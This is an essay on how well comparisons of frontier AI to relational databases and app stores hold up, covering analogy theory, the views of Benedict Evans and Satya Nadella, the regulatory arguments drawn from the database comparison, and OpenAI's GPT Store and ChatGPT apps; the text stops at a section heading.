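# Comparing Frontier AI to Databases and App Stores: How Well the Analogies Fit and How They Shape Policy

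## Relational databases, app stores, frontier AI and how an analogy works as an argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Executives, analysts and investors often explain it by comparing it to an older, more familiar product. Some compare an AI model to a relational database, software that stores data in linked tables and is built into many business programs. Others compare AI firms to the owners of app stores, the marketplaces where other companies sell software for phones.

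Both comparisons usually come with advice for governments. People who compare AI to a database tend to favour rules for particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, over rules for the model itself. People who compare it to an app store tend to worry about the power of whoever owns it. Critics of both comparisons reply that databases and app stores are too narrow and too passive to compare with systems that work across many fields and act on their own. To judge the dispute, a reader needs to know roughly how the three products work and what an analogy must do to support a conclusion.

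### What a relational database does

Databases in the 1960s were so rigidly structured that specialists often had to write a whole program to retrieve one piece of information, according to IBM's *The relational database*. Codd (1970), in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*, showed how easily such programs broke. He described five reasonable ways to arrange a file of parts and the projects that used them. A program written to list one project's parts under one arrangement would fail under at least three of the other four.

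Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed that users should see only tables and should not have to know how the machine stored them. Each row is one record, each column has a label, and the order of the rows means nothing. A column called the primary key identifies each row. A foreign key is a column that holds the primary keys of another table, and so links the two. A small shop might keep these:

Customers

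| customer_id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amara | Leeds |
| 2 | Ben | York |
| 3 | Chloe | Leeds |

Orders

| order_id | customer_id | product |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | kettle |
| 102 | 2 | kettle |
| 103 | 3 | lamp |

In SQL, the usual language for questions to such a database, a request for the Leeds customers who ordered a kettle looks like this:

```
SELECT name
FROM customers JOIN orders
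  ON customers.customer_id = orders.customer_id
WHERE city = 'Leeds' AND product = 'kettle';
```

The software matches each order to a customer by customer number, discards every pair that fails either condition, and prints the one remaining name, Amara. A person could do the same by hand. People determined everything the answer depends on by choosing the columns, entering the rows and writing the conditions. If the answer is wrong, a clerk can find the error in a row or in the query. The owner can't use the database to find out why Ben bought a kettle, because nobody created a column for customers' reasons.

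### One app's way through a store

Suppose two people write a sleep-tracking app for the iPhone and want to charge for extra features. They upload the program to Apple, which checks it against its guidelines. According to Apple's *App Review*, the company reviews an average of 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours and emails the developer when a submission's status changes.

Apple rejected 2,093,244 of the 9,100,620 App Store submissions it reviewed, or about 23%, according to AppFollow's *iOS App Store Review Guidelines 2026*, which takes its figures from Apple's 2025 transparency report. The figures count submissions, so an app that fails twice and then passes is counted three times.

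Once the app passes, Apple lists it, customers buy the extra features, and Apple takes a commission. The standard rate has long been 30% (PPC Land, *Apple cuts App Store China fees*, 2026). Under Apple's *App Store Small Business Program*, newcomers can pay 15% until their proceeds for the year pass $1 million. For a newcomer in the program, Apple takes $1.50 of a $10 purchase below that limit and $3 above it.

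Apple's commission rates have begun to differ by region. Apple cut its standard commission to 25% in mainland China in March 2026. In the European Union, the terms in Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU*, which took effect on 1 October 2026, set standard rates of 26% for sales through Apple's own payment system, 20% for sales through another payment processor in the app, and 15% for purchases made elsewhere through a link in the app. In the United States, a dispute over a 27% commission on linked purchases has reached the Supreme Court (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Partially Backs Apple In Epic High Court Contempt Case*).

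Apple owns the platform, meaning the product on which other firms build theirs, but it wrote none of the sleep-tracking app. Under the EU terms, it can remove an app whose developer fails to pay the commission, including commission on sales that Apple did not process.

### Frontier AI, and how a prompt differs from a query

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven frontier models in May 2026, from American, French and Chinese developers. Any such list dates quickly because "frontier" only means the most advanced at the time.

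Nobody writes down the rules that a frontier AI model follows. Its developers start with a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They run text and other data through the model, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Later rounds of training adjust them further so that the model favours answers that people or automated checks have marked as good. The resulting patterns are implicit and probabilistic, which is how the technology analyst Evans describes machine learning in general in *Ways to think about machine learning*. Developers choose the data and the procedure, but they learn much of what the model can do by trying it afterwards. Sexton describes the abilities that emerge as powerful and unpredictable. A single trained model can be used for software development, scientific research, teaching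 and office work.

A model by itself only turns input into output. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps. To make one, a developer connects a model to a harness, a program that can operate other software. The model's output specifies an action, the harness carries it out and feeds back the result, and this repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. Sexton gives OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples, and points out that rules written for models will not cover these systems.

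According to Smart People I Know's blog post *Generative AI = relational databases*, the prompt that a user types "is also a query", and the Wikipedia pages in the training data resemble tables. The comparison holds up to a point, since in both cases a person asks and software answers using material that someone supplied earlier. But training produces parameters rather than storing the pages as rows, so no one can correct a mistaken fact by finding its cell and editing it.

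If the shop's owner puts the kettle question to a model that has no access to her tables, she may still get a name, but it will be a guess. If she pastes the tables into the prompt, a good model will very probably answer "Amara", though without the guarantee that comes from matching customer numbers in the database. She can also ask the model why people in York buy kettles in October and get some plausible reasons, which the database has no column for. If she gives an agent access to the shop's system, it might write the SQL itself, run it, and email Amara a discount code. The database is then one of the agent's tools, which makes it hard to maintain that the two are the same kind of thing.

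### The form of the argument and its test

The blog post then concludes that because people do not think of databases as intelligent, they should not think of generative AI as intelligent either. This is an argument by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the general form of such arguments. A (familiar) source S is similar to a target T, the thing in question, in certain known respects. S has some further feature Q. Therefore, T also has Q or something like it. The premises never guarantee the conclusion, and their support for it ranges from very strong to almost none.

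The number of similarities is a poor guide to how well an analogy supports its conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. Shared features, however many, give reason to expect the source's outcome in the target only if they produced that outcome rather than merely accompanying it.

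In a 1966 book, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse held that an analogy is acceptable only if the features inside the source are linked by "causal relations in some acceptable scientific sense", as quoted in the revised version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. She used terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of source features that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The conclusion of an argument by analogy always comes from the neutral analogy. Hesse thought this group was what made an analogy useful, and CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models* reproduces a passage in which she writes that one of an analogy's main functions is "to suggest extensions of the theory".

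Hesse also required that the negative analogy, the set of known differences between the two things compared, include nothing essential to the causal explanation. For instance, physicists modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, and in her view they had to give up the analogy when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

A case from pharmacology passes the test. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done until then. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and trials on animals and then on people confirmed this. The positive analogy included few similarities, but a drug's structure strongly influences its effects, and the curled tail was a sign that meperidine was acting on the body as morphine does.

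Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets is much weaker. The planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, they rotate, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" that they too had inhabitants. These similarities are real, but nobody had shown that moons or rotation cause life, and Reid's list omits water and temperature, which are far more likely to matter. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the properties that might matter. The philosopher Susan Stebbing judged it less harshly because Reid had claimed so little.

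Hesse's causal condition is arguably too strict. When Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew that in the laboratory these properties occurred together with attraction to points, but he knew of no causal connection between them, and he called for an experiment to test the prediction. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore requires only a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection in the source and no critical difference in the target. This looser condition helps little when comparing technologies. Relational databases have one commercial history and app stores have a handful, which is too few to establish a correlation, so anyone who argues from them has to explain what caused what.

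### Why a weak analogy can still persuade

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), Dedre Gentner proposed that people interpret an analogy by carrying over the relations between objects and discarding the attributes of individual objects. For example, people told that a battery is like a reservoir infer that both store energy and release it to power something, not that batteries are wet or large.

People do not carry all relations across equally when they interpret an analogy. In the comparison of the atom to the solar system, they keep "the sun is more massive than the planet" and drop "the sun is hotter than the planet", although the two statements have the same form. Mass is part of a connected system with force, distance and motion, where a change in one alters the others, and temperature is not part of that system. Gentner called this preference for connected systems the systematicity principle.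 She cited studies in which people wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb". They wrote mostly about relations, and the analogies they rated most apt were those for which they had written the most about relations.

None of this means that an analogy is sound, and Gentner wrote that whether to accept the inferences is "a separate matter". Critics have shown that a close structural match can still support a weak inference. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and probably a better home for life then, because cold works against life. Yet a rule that rewards structural match would favour life on Mars today, because the present-day planet matches Antarctica more closely.

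Analogies also "invite projection of inferences", as Gentner (2025) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*. An app store is a well-connected system in which the owner controls access that developers need, and can therefore charge for it. On Gentner's account, a listener who accepts that AI firms resemble app stores will be inclined to assume that all of this is true of AI firms too, including the parts nobody has checked. Experiments on metaphor can test whether that changes the policies people favour.

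### Explaining, predicting and justifying a rule

How much a faulty match matters depends on the analogy's purpose. A teacher who says that an unknown thing is a bit like a familiar one is only giving the learner a starting point, and Science-Education-Research's *Beware of phantom metaphors* points out that an imperfect match does no harm there. A reservoir is a good introduction to the battery despite the many differences between them.

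An analogy needs stronger support when it is used for prediction. Engineers have estimated the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, which works because equations of the same form govern the twisting of the structure and the flow of an ideal fluid. Few analogies outside physics have such a guarantee, and those without one have to be judged by the causal test.

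An analogy used to justify a rule must also show that the reason for the rule applies to the new case, because a legal duty is a decision and doesn't follow automatically from a shared feature. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill after a snail got into her bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed reasonable care because harm was foreseeable and the consumer had no chance to examine the product first. A later court extended the duty to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The duty did not extend to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its defects. A crane resembles a lift at least as much as a lift resembles a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts based their decisions on whether the injured person had an opportunity to inspect.

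The same comparison can serve all of these purposes, and speakers often switch between them without saying so. "AI is like a database" may help a newcomer see how one technology can be part of many products. If the comparison is used to forecast that no single firm will dominate AI, the forecast depends on what kept any one firm from dominating databases. Someone who uses it to argue that governments should regulate only the uses of AI has to give the reason for treating databases that way, then show that the reason still holds for a system that can write the query, run it and act on the answer.

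## The database comparison and the objections to it

Evans published *Ways to think about machine learning* in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. People were discussing machine learning in slogans such as "data is the new oil", and he thought they would learn more from the history of relational databases. Other writers and executives have since applied the comparison to frontier models, which differ a good deal from the systems he was describing. Some steps of his argument apply to these models better than others.

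### From Oracle to washing machines

According to Evans, once databases let a firm easily look up which customers in one city had bought a certain product, other companies built new kinds of business software on top of them. Oracle sold the databases, and SAP used them to build software that ran global supply chains. He credited those supply chains with making Apple and Starbucks possible.

Oracle did not end up owning the products that other companies built on databases. By the 1990s nearly all business software ran on a relational database, yet nobody predicted that Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, would fail because Oracle "has all the database". The database had become an enabling layer, a technology that is built into many products but that the public seldom buys on its own. Evans expected machine learning to become one too, with nearly every product containing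 some and nobody caring.

Evans also explained that databases had hardly any network effects, so no supplier took the whole market. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others use it too. The supermarket chain Safeway's database doesn't get better when the bulldozer maker Caterpillar buys the same software. Evans thought much the same would hold for machine learning because data is not fungible, meaning that one kind can't stand in for another. More handwriting samples improve a handwriting recogniser and more turbine readings help to predict turbine failures, but neither kind of data helps with the other task.

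He therefore expected many separate automations rather than one general machine. In the 1950s people imagined humanoid robots doing the housework, but they got washing machines, which have no general intelligence and can't do the dishes. Each use of machine learning would need its own data, implementation and route to market, and often its own company. He had met a car seat supplier that used a cheap smartphone camera sensor and a small neural network to spot wrinkles in the fabric, which people had previously checked by eye.

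The Safeway example supports only part of this, because a database product doesn't learn from the records in it. Safeway's records could never have improved Caterpillar's copy. A machine-learning system does learn from data, so the history of databases can't show whether one customer's data would help another. That depends on the system and on how its developer trains it. Evans's forecast therefore depended on his separate claim about data, which fairly described the specialised systems of 2018.

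In October of that year, the programmer Erik Bernhardsson made a blunter version of the comparison, which Willison (2018) quotes on his blog. Bernhardsson wrote that relational databases were now a commodity but powered more of the world's economy than AI ever would, and that "no company has a 'relational database strategy'". A year later, Evans gave executives similar advice in *The deployment phase of machine learning*. He wrote that a big company has dozens or hundreds of databases from dozens of suppliers, some built in-house, some common to its industry and some generic. To choose an AI supplier, it should remember how it chose its cloud and software suppliers. This is sensible advice about purchasing, but Bernhardsson's remark gives no evidence for his forecast, which has no end date.

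In the 2018 essay, Evans discussed the limits of a different metaphor. He liked to say that machine learning gives a company "infinite interns", or perhaps infinite ten-year-olds, who can sort a million photographs without any expertise. He thought the software available then could match a ten-year-old and perhaps a fifteen-year-old, but added, "It might never get to the intern." He said the metaphor broke down with AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that worked out strategies for the board game Go by playing against itself, because such a system can find patterns that no person would recognise. The database comparison has the same limit, since a query can only return what somebody put in the tables. In 2023, Evans described ChatGPT as an intern that could write a hundred first drafts, provided someone checked them.

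### When one model does many jobs

Language models contradicted the part of the forecast that said each problem would need a separate system, with its own data and implementation. In a January 2026 essay that Willison (2026) excerpts, the novelist Robin Sloan observes that researchers trained every earlier landmark system, from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaFold, for one particular purpose. They trained language models for a purpose too, but found that the result worked across a vast range of tasks. Sloan was arguing that general AI had already arrived, and the excerpt mentions neither Evans nor databases, but his observation still contradicts that part of the forecast. A model that drafts a contract can also repair a spreadsheet formula without retraining.

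In *Unbundling AI*, Evans (2023) accepted that "one piece of software could become any tool" but doubted that people would want to use it that way. Someone could run a small business entirely in Excel, using nested formulas for invoices, but QuickBooks exists because the controls and suggestions that suit one task eventually become a separate product. He expected companies to wrap general models in single-purpose tools for the same reason. In *Building AI products*, which Mosaic Ventures republished, he added that electric motors are a general-purpose technology, but shoppers buy drills, washing machines and blenders rather than boxes of motors. On a slide in his presentation *AI Eats the World* (2025), he noted that mainframes ran one application, PCs ran dozens, and the typical large American company now uses 400 to 500 online applications. He placed language models next in this series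 and asked what they will let companies automate.

In 2018 Evans expected separate machine learning products because each needed different data. By 2023 he expected the products to share an underlying model but remain separate, because each needs a different interface, a sales force and an understanding of what a law firm or an accountant wants. The newer reason fits databases better, since Oracle sold the same engine to very different customers, whereas the machine learning of 2018 had no common engine to sell. Root Nodes' *Ways To Think About AI*, which revisits the 2018 essay six years later, calls the analogy "more true than ever" because language models, like databases, will sit inside most software.

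It is harder to judge how much the products built on top will add. Oracle's database contained no knowledge of how sales teams work, so Salesforce had to supply all of it. A language model already contains a good deal of such knowledge, and it can write software. In 2023, Evans could not tell whether the market would consist of many small, cheap models or a few expensive ones that reached "much further up the stack", into the work that separate software companies now do.

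He was more certain that a language model doesn't do a database's job. When he asked ChatGPT for his own biography, it gave the right kind of university and the right kind of jobs but didn't reliably name the real ones. "This is not a database," he wrote. In July 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that language models "look like better databases" but are wrong often enough that companies have to build a lot of product around them. He was describing the models of 2023 and 2024. In any case, the objection is about what a model does, and it doesn't affect the economic argument. For example, a bank could put a model in every product it sells and still keep its customers' balances in a database.

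Evans now considers AI more important than he did in 2018. In Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, a podcast interview transcript, he responds to people who compare AI to electricity or the industrial revolution by calling it the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". His base case is another platform shift, in which companies build everything new around AI for ten or fifteen years, jobs are affected much as they were in earlier shifts, and then "it'll just be software".

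He has also become less certain that the industry will end up looking like the database industry. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, an essay from February 2026, Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with competitive frontier models and saw no network effect that would let one of them take a lasting lead. But he thought rising costs might squeeze out all but a handful, as happened in airliners and advanced chips. He mentioned the outcome most like databases, a huge number of models of every shape and size, as another possibility in a footnote that ends "We just don't know." Three months later, Evans (2026) described models on a slide as commodities "so far". He also doesn't think an oligopoly would necessarily control what others build, since TSMC's near-monopoly on the most advanced chips gives it little power over the apps that run on them.

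### Nadella's databases and Patel's pooled learning

In *Satya Nadella*, an interview from November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive about a single dominant model, and Nadella answered by comparing AI to databases. Patel said that Nadella is valuable to Microsoft because of what he has learned there over thirty years, while copies of today's models don't build up experience this way after release. Patel then asked what would happen once models could learn on the job. In his scenario, copies of the leading model would work throughout the economy, each learning a different job. Unlike human colleagues, they could merge what they had learned into one model, which could then do every job and would attract still more users.

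This directly contradicts the Safeway step, although Patel didn't mention Evans. If he is right, Safeway's copy of a model does get better because Caterpillar bought the same model. Gas turbine data may still be useless for reading handwriting, but a single model would have learned from both kinds of data.

Nadella conceded that if one model were the only one in broad use, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop". But he denied that the world looked like this. Developers, he said, already used several models for coding, and any one model's dominance was shrinking by the day. "It's like databases," he said. People always ask whether one database could serve every purpose, but companies use different types for different purposes. He accepted that continual learning would give a model some network effects, but he didn't expect them in every field,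 country and market segment at once.

Nadella's reply describes the market of 2025, but Patel had asked about continual learning, which the models of that year lacked. Both men would expect several competing models before continual learning arrives, so the existence of several is little evidence about what happens afterwards. Nadella's condition is also stricter than Patel's argument requires. Suppose three models each served a third of the economy, and each combined what it learned from all its customers. No firm would have a monopoly, but a newcomer would start far behind, because each new customer would improve the model for its other customers, which has never been true of databases.

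Later in the interview, Nadella gave a stronger reason to expect many models. He said governments and companies dislike depending on one supplier, so they will insist on alternatives, including an open-source model to which they can move their data. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis and the other interviewer, replied that buyers have no such alternative for semiconductors, since cars and refrigerators everywhere contain chips made in Taiwan. Nadella answered that countries have learned from the pandemic and will now pay for resilience, though slowly. His argument is about what buyers will demand, so it could hold even if the technology favours a single winner. But the chip example shows that buyers can depend on a supplier for a long time even when they would rather not.

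Evans makes the same exception as Nadella. In his February 2026 essay, he names continuous learning as the most obvious breakthrough that could create a network effect, and adds that "we can't plan for that happening". An investor might reasonably accept that, but a government that bases a lasting policy on the comparison can't so easily ignore the one development that both men say would invalidate it.

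Nadella kept the analogy for at least two more months. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) reports him on 20 January 2026 telling companies that they could use several models, or make smaller, cheaper ones by distillation, which means training them on a powerful model's output. He gave an interview to the *All-In* podcast at Davos the same week. Stellar Moments' *Satya Nadella on AI's Business Revolution* (2026), a secondhand summary dated 21 January, reports him recalling that in the 1990s every database used SQL, until document databases and open-source systems such as Postgres broke the market up. He expected models to multiply in the same way, perhaps until there were as many models as firms.

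Nadella draws a different lesson than Evans does. Evans describes the layer above the database, where Salesforce built a product that Oracle did not own, while Nadella describes how the databases themselves became more numerous and varied. Either pattern could recur in AI without the other. A handful of near-identical models could support thousands of independent products, or hundreds of specialised models could all belong to companies that also sell the finished products.

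By June 2026 Nadella had dropped the database comparison. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said he had first thought of models as "stateless APIs", services that answer a request and remember nothing. Then he thought they might be like databases, but "they're really more than that". He now says each company has to build a "learning machine", as part of his plan for a "frontier ecosystem" of many firms. The company writes private tests of what counts as good work, builds a training environment from its own records, lets competing models train in it, and keeps the improvements for itself.

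Nadella didn't say what databases lacked, but he probably meant learning, which is central to his new picture and which databases don't do. He also told Stratechery that a company needs such a machine in a world where "network effects of AI exist". In 2018 Evans argued that one firm's data would be of no use to another. Nadella now advises firms to keep what their models learn to themselves, which would hardly be necessary if nobody else could benefit from it. He still concludes that there will be many models, but that conclusion now depends on what companies choose to protect.

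### Who gains if the model is only a database

Josh Bersin, an analyst of the human-resources industry, made the same comparison for corporate buyers in *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* in June 2026. He remembers Oracle, Sybase, Informix and Ingres competing in the 1990s over features such as stored procedures, which are small programs kept inside the database. Over time it stopped mattering which database a company used, and attention moved to the applications. He expects a similar shift with language models. In his example, the language model is a tiny fraction of a good system for training new employees, which also needs agreement on its contents, material for each role and country, and rules for keeping it up to date.

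Bersin cites research on more than 200 companies, of which only about 8% were building real business applications with AI. This suggests that most companies haven't yet done the work he describes. It doesn't show that models are interchangeable, because companies that haven't built anything have had no reason to compare them. His own product, Galileo, is better evidence of interchangeability. It took almost four years to build, currently uses Anthropic's Claude, and works with most other models.

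He also sells Galileo, along with training and certification, and customers have more reason to pay for the application if they think the model matters little. The comparison also suits its other proponents. Evans was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, from 2014 to 2020, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). The 2018 essay uses one of the firm's investments, the grocery service Instacart, as an example. Investors in software startups do well if those companies can build on a common layer without losing the profits to its owner. Evans, who is now independent, still thinks they can.

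Microsoft sells databases, rents out computing power for running other companies' models, makes its own models and has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. It gains if customers use many models through its cloud or buy the tools for a "learning machine". In the November interview, Nadella pointed to the opposite interest of independent AI labs, which have to publish large revenue projections because they need to raise money. The belief that the best model will capture most of the value helps them raise it.

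This doesn't make the comparison wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from outside the group that benefits. Dylan Patel offered some when he told Nadella that profit margins at the model companies had grown during 2025 even as open-source models multiplied. Sellers of a commodity would normally expect their margins to shrink as competing products multiply.

### From answering queries to doing the work

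The database comparison depends on a software company standing between the engine and the customer. Oracle's database could not call a sales lead or draft an invoice, so someone had to write a program that could. Patel questioned whether AI models would stay limited in this way. He described models that progress from two-minute tasks to days of unsupervised work, until a model company can charge thousands of dollars for what is in effect a colleague. This colleague could use any software and move a customer's data from one product to another. He asked why the model companies would not then take the profits, and why the software around the model would matter.

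Nadella partly agreed, saying the models' growing abilities had probably disproved the idea that anyone could "wrap a model and build a successful company." But an agent still needs a computer, somewhere to store its work, an identity, security and a record of what it did. Microsoft could sell all of these, and he expected its business selling tools for people to become one selling infrastructure for agents. Patel objected that a model able to use a computer like a person would need no special link to Excel. Nadella answered that agents work more cheaply with purpose-built tools than by operating the screen.

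Nadella's defence gives the model a different role than the comparison does. In his June interview he describes an agent that continually queries the database under Microsoft 365, the company's office software, and uses the data to reason, plan and act. The database is one of the agent's tools, as in the kettle shop. Nadella expects demand for databases to grow because agents will use so many of them.

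Dylan Patel added that AI companies are training models to convert old mainframe systems to modern ones and to turn Excel files used as makeshift databases into real SQL databases. People could always do this work, but it often cost too much. If models make it cheap, customers can leave their software suppliers more easily, and some of the firms that Evans and Bersin expect to prosper by building on the models would lose one of their protections. Database companies never offered their customers anything comparable, so their history is a poor guide to whether these firms will keep their share.

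### The policies people draw from databases

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, said in a November 2023 statement quoted by Willison that AI technology itself no more needs regulation "than databases or transistors" do. He opposed limits on the size of models or the computing power used to train them, which he likened to limits on the size of databases. Bianca Wylie, a Canadian writer on technology policy, made a similar argument to a parliamentary committee. According to openparliament.ca, she said that AI is pattern matching and advanced statistics, and that "We didn't regulate databases." She meant the software, since many countries have long had privacy laws about the data people may store in databases.

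Others reach the same recommendation by comparing AI to different tools. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French model developer Mistral, objected in 2023 to a proposal that the European Union's AI Act should cover foundation models, which underlie many applications. He said that governments ban malware but do not regulate C, the programming language people write it in (quoted in Willison, 2023). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, compared models to web browsers, calculators and word processors. He said that if makers of general tools were legally liable, only big companies with large legal teams could make them (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wanted rules for risky uses in areas such as health care and criminal justice.

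Howard also argues that the maker of a general tool can't ensure that nobody will ever do harm with it. This is plainly true of a database, whose owner decides what to store and what to ask, but only partly true of a frontier model, because the developer's later rounds of training shape how the model responds to every user. The developer therefore has some control that Oracle never had over its customers' queries. And if an agent takes a harmful step that its user never requested, a rule about the user's choices addresses only part of the cause. Mensch's argument could also need revising, because he said that nothing in the behaviour of these models justified new rules, and their behaviour can change. He also had a direct interest in avoiding such rules, since Mistral sells models.

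Evans has been more tentative about regulation than Chollet. In his 2019 essay *Face recognition and AI ethics*, he recalled that people in the 1970s and 1980s worried that databases would contain bad data and would build society's prejudices into machinery. He expected regulation of AI to "take many forms", in the words of a summary reposted by the blog Really Duck Soup (2019). In *AI and problems of scale* (2024), he cited the British Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict hundreds of innocent branch managers. "You can't regulate away bugs," he argued, and much of the remedy lies in making sure people know that such systems fail. He opens another essay by asking whether anyone should write laws about a technology that different industries will use in entirely different ways. He seems to favour rules for particular uses, but he does not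 explicitly reject every rule for models.

Regulating uses is also difficult if AI is as general as Sloan says. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Simon Grimm calls detailed regulation by use case "untenable" because predicting the uses of AI is like predicting the uses of electricity in 1882, when Edison opened his first power station. One of his examples is a Polish doctor who took a week to build an AI service that guides patients after they leave hospital. European law might class that service as high-risk. Grimm wants Europeans to be freer to use AI and isn't asking for stricter rules on models. But his argument counts against any plan to leave models unregulated and list dangerous uses instead, because the list will always be out of date.

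Nadella himself has made the case for encouraging adoption. At Davos he warned that the AI boom could falter without wider use. He had earlier told Patel that a country gains by using leading technology throughout its economy, whether or not it has the leading AI industry. This fits the database comparison well, since few countries had a company like Oracle but all of them could use databases. Nadella didn't base his argument on that comparison, though, and a government could promote adoption and still regulate the models.

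The claim that governments needn't worry much about monopoly relies more on inference than any other part of the case. Evans's market forecast supports it. In a 2026 podcast interview, he said that without network effects there should be "competition indefinitely", according to Podcast Digest's summary, *The most rational take on AI you’ll hear this year*. But he also suggested that costs might reduce the field to a handful of firms, and he didn't say that competition authorities should refrain from acting. Chollet, who made the most direct use of databases in arguing about regulation, named two things that may need regulating: the reckless deployment of harmful applications and "monopolistic behavior on the part of certain LLM providers".

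## The app-store comparison: open platform or gatekeeper

In Evans's account of databases, Oracle did not end up owning what other companies built on its product. An app store's owner doesn't own the apps either, but it decides which ones customers can find and usually takes a share of what customers pay. People who compare AI companies to app-store owners therefore agree that the owner matters, but disagree about whether that is good for other firms.

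The history of Apple's App Store supports both the open-platform and the gatekeeper view. The store gave small developers customers they could not have reached alone, but it also left them dependent on a company that writes the rules, sets the commission and sells its own apps. AI companies have cited the access to customers to recruit developers, and the dependence to warn against their rivals.

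### OpenAI's attempts to build a store

OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024. A GPT here is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has set up for one purpose by giving it instructions, files to consult and tools such as web search. Making one takes no programming, and users had made more than 3 million in two months, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. The first ones the company featured included a trail guide and a maths and science tutor. Axios' *OpenAI debuts its GPT Store for custom chatbots* (2024) compared the store to the iPhone's, which had let developers create programs far beyond what Apple had envisioned, and suggested that OpenAI's might also yield useful tools that the company would never have made itself.

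The figure of 3 million overstates the resemblance to an app store. A developer who submits an app to Apple has written a working program, while the maker of a simple GPT has written instructions for OpenAI's model to follow.

Payment also worked differently. On the App Store, a customer pays the developer and Apple deducts a commission. OpenAI planned to pay American builders itself, starting in the first quarter of 2024, based on how much people used their GPTs, so it would have decided how much that use was worth. Analytics India Magazine reported that OpenAI began testing these payments with small groups of builders. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT Store has Left Some Developers in the Lurch*, which summarises a WIRED report, OpenAI invited only a select few to the pilot and left out Josh Brent Villocido, whose Books GPT it had featured at the launch. Many builders also complained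 that they couldn't see how their GPTs were doing, and some inserted advertisements or affiliate links to earn money.

OpenAI is retiring GPTs. People with personal accounts can no longer create them, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces. The company wants creators to move their work to plugins, which combine instructions, files and connections to other services. OpenAI had phased out an earlier kind of plugin to make way for GPTs, and Gizmodo quoted a developer at the time who said, "Plug-ins were superior to Custom GPTs." On OpenAI's community forum, a thread about access problems in the latest move has drawn 112 replies.

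Apps came between the two generations of plugins and resembled Apple's store more closely because outside companies supplied real services. OpenAI launched the first ones in October 2025, letting users ask Spotify for a playlist or browse Zillow's houses on a map without leaving the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) offered developers access to more than 800 million users and promised details about payment later. When the company opened submissions to everyone that December, it let developers link to their own sites to sell physical goods and was still "exploring additional monetization options" (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025).

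OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* still allow developers to sell only physical goods. The guidelines now govern the directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two people with the sleep-tracking app could let existing subscribers sign in through ChatGPT and use what they had already paid for, but they could not sell the extra features there or link to the page where customers buy them. Apple would allow the $10 sale and take $1.50 of it.

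The results so far are modest. After six months ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) described them as "hidden away" and said partner companies had limited what the integrations could do. Developers also complained of slow approvals. OpenAI replied that it was "still early" and that the company wanted to make the platform "more reliable, more predictable", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*.

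By spring 2026 the count had risen to almost 900, with another 353 "connectors" for Anthropic's Claude, according to tracking-site figures cited in Digiday's *Retailers are rushing to build AI apps*. The number of apps is poor evidence of success. Dimitri Ewald, chief of staff at Alpic, which builds and distributes such apps, said that retailers who see their competitors in ChatGPT want to be there too, but that "adoption and conversion are pretty low" and people didn't know the apps existed. His admission deserves some weight because his firm gains when retailers order more apps. OpenAI also tried handling purchases itself through a feature called Instant Checkout, but people involved said that it didn't drive sales and that some merchants disliked having OpenAI oversee the payment. Digiday reports that OpenAI discontinued the feature, although the company's guidelines still describe a beta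 version for selected marketplaces.

A store inside a chatbot could work, but the hopeful comparison with Apple's is still a forecast. Apple's store is worth imitating because developers built businesses on it, and there is little sign yet that anyone has done so on OpenAI's.

### Nadella's warning about the frontier

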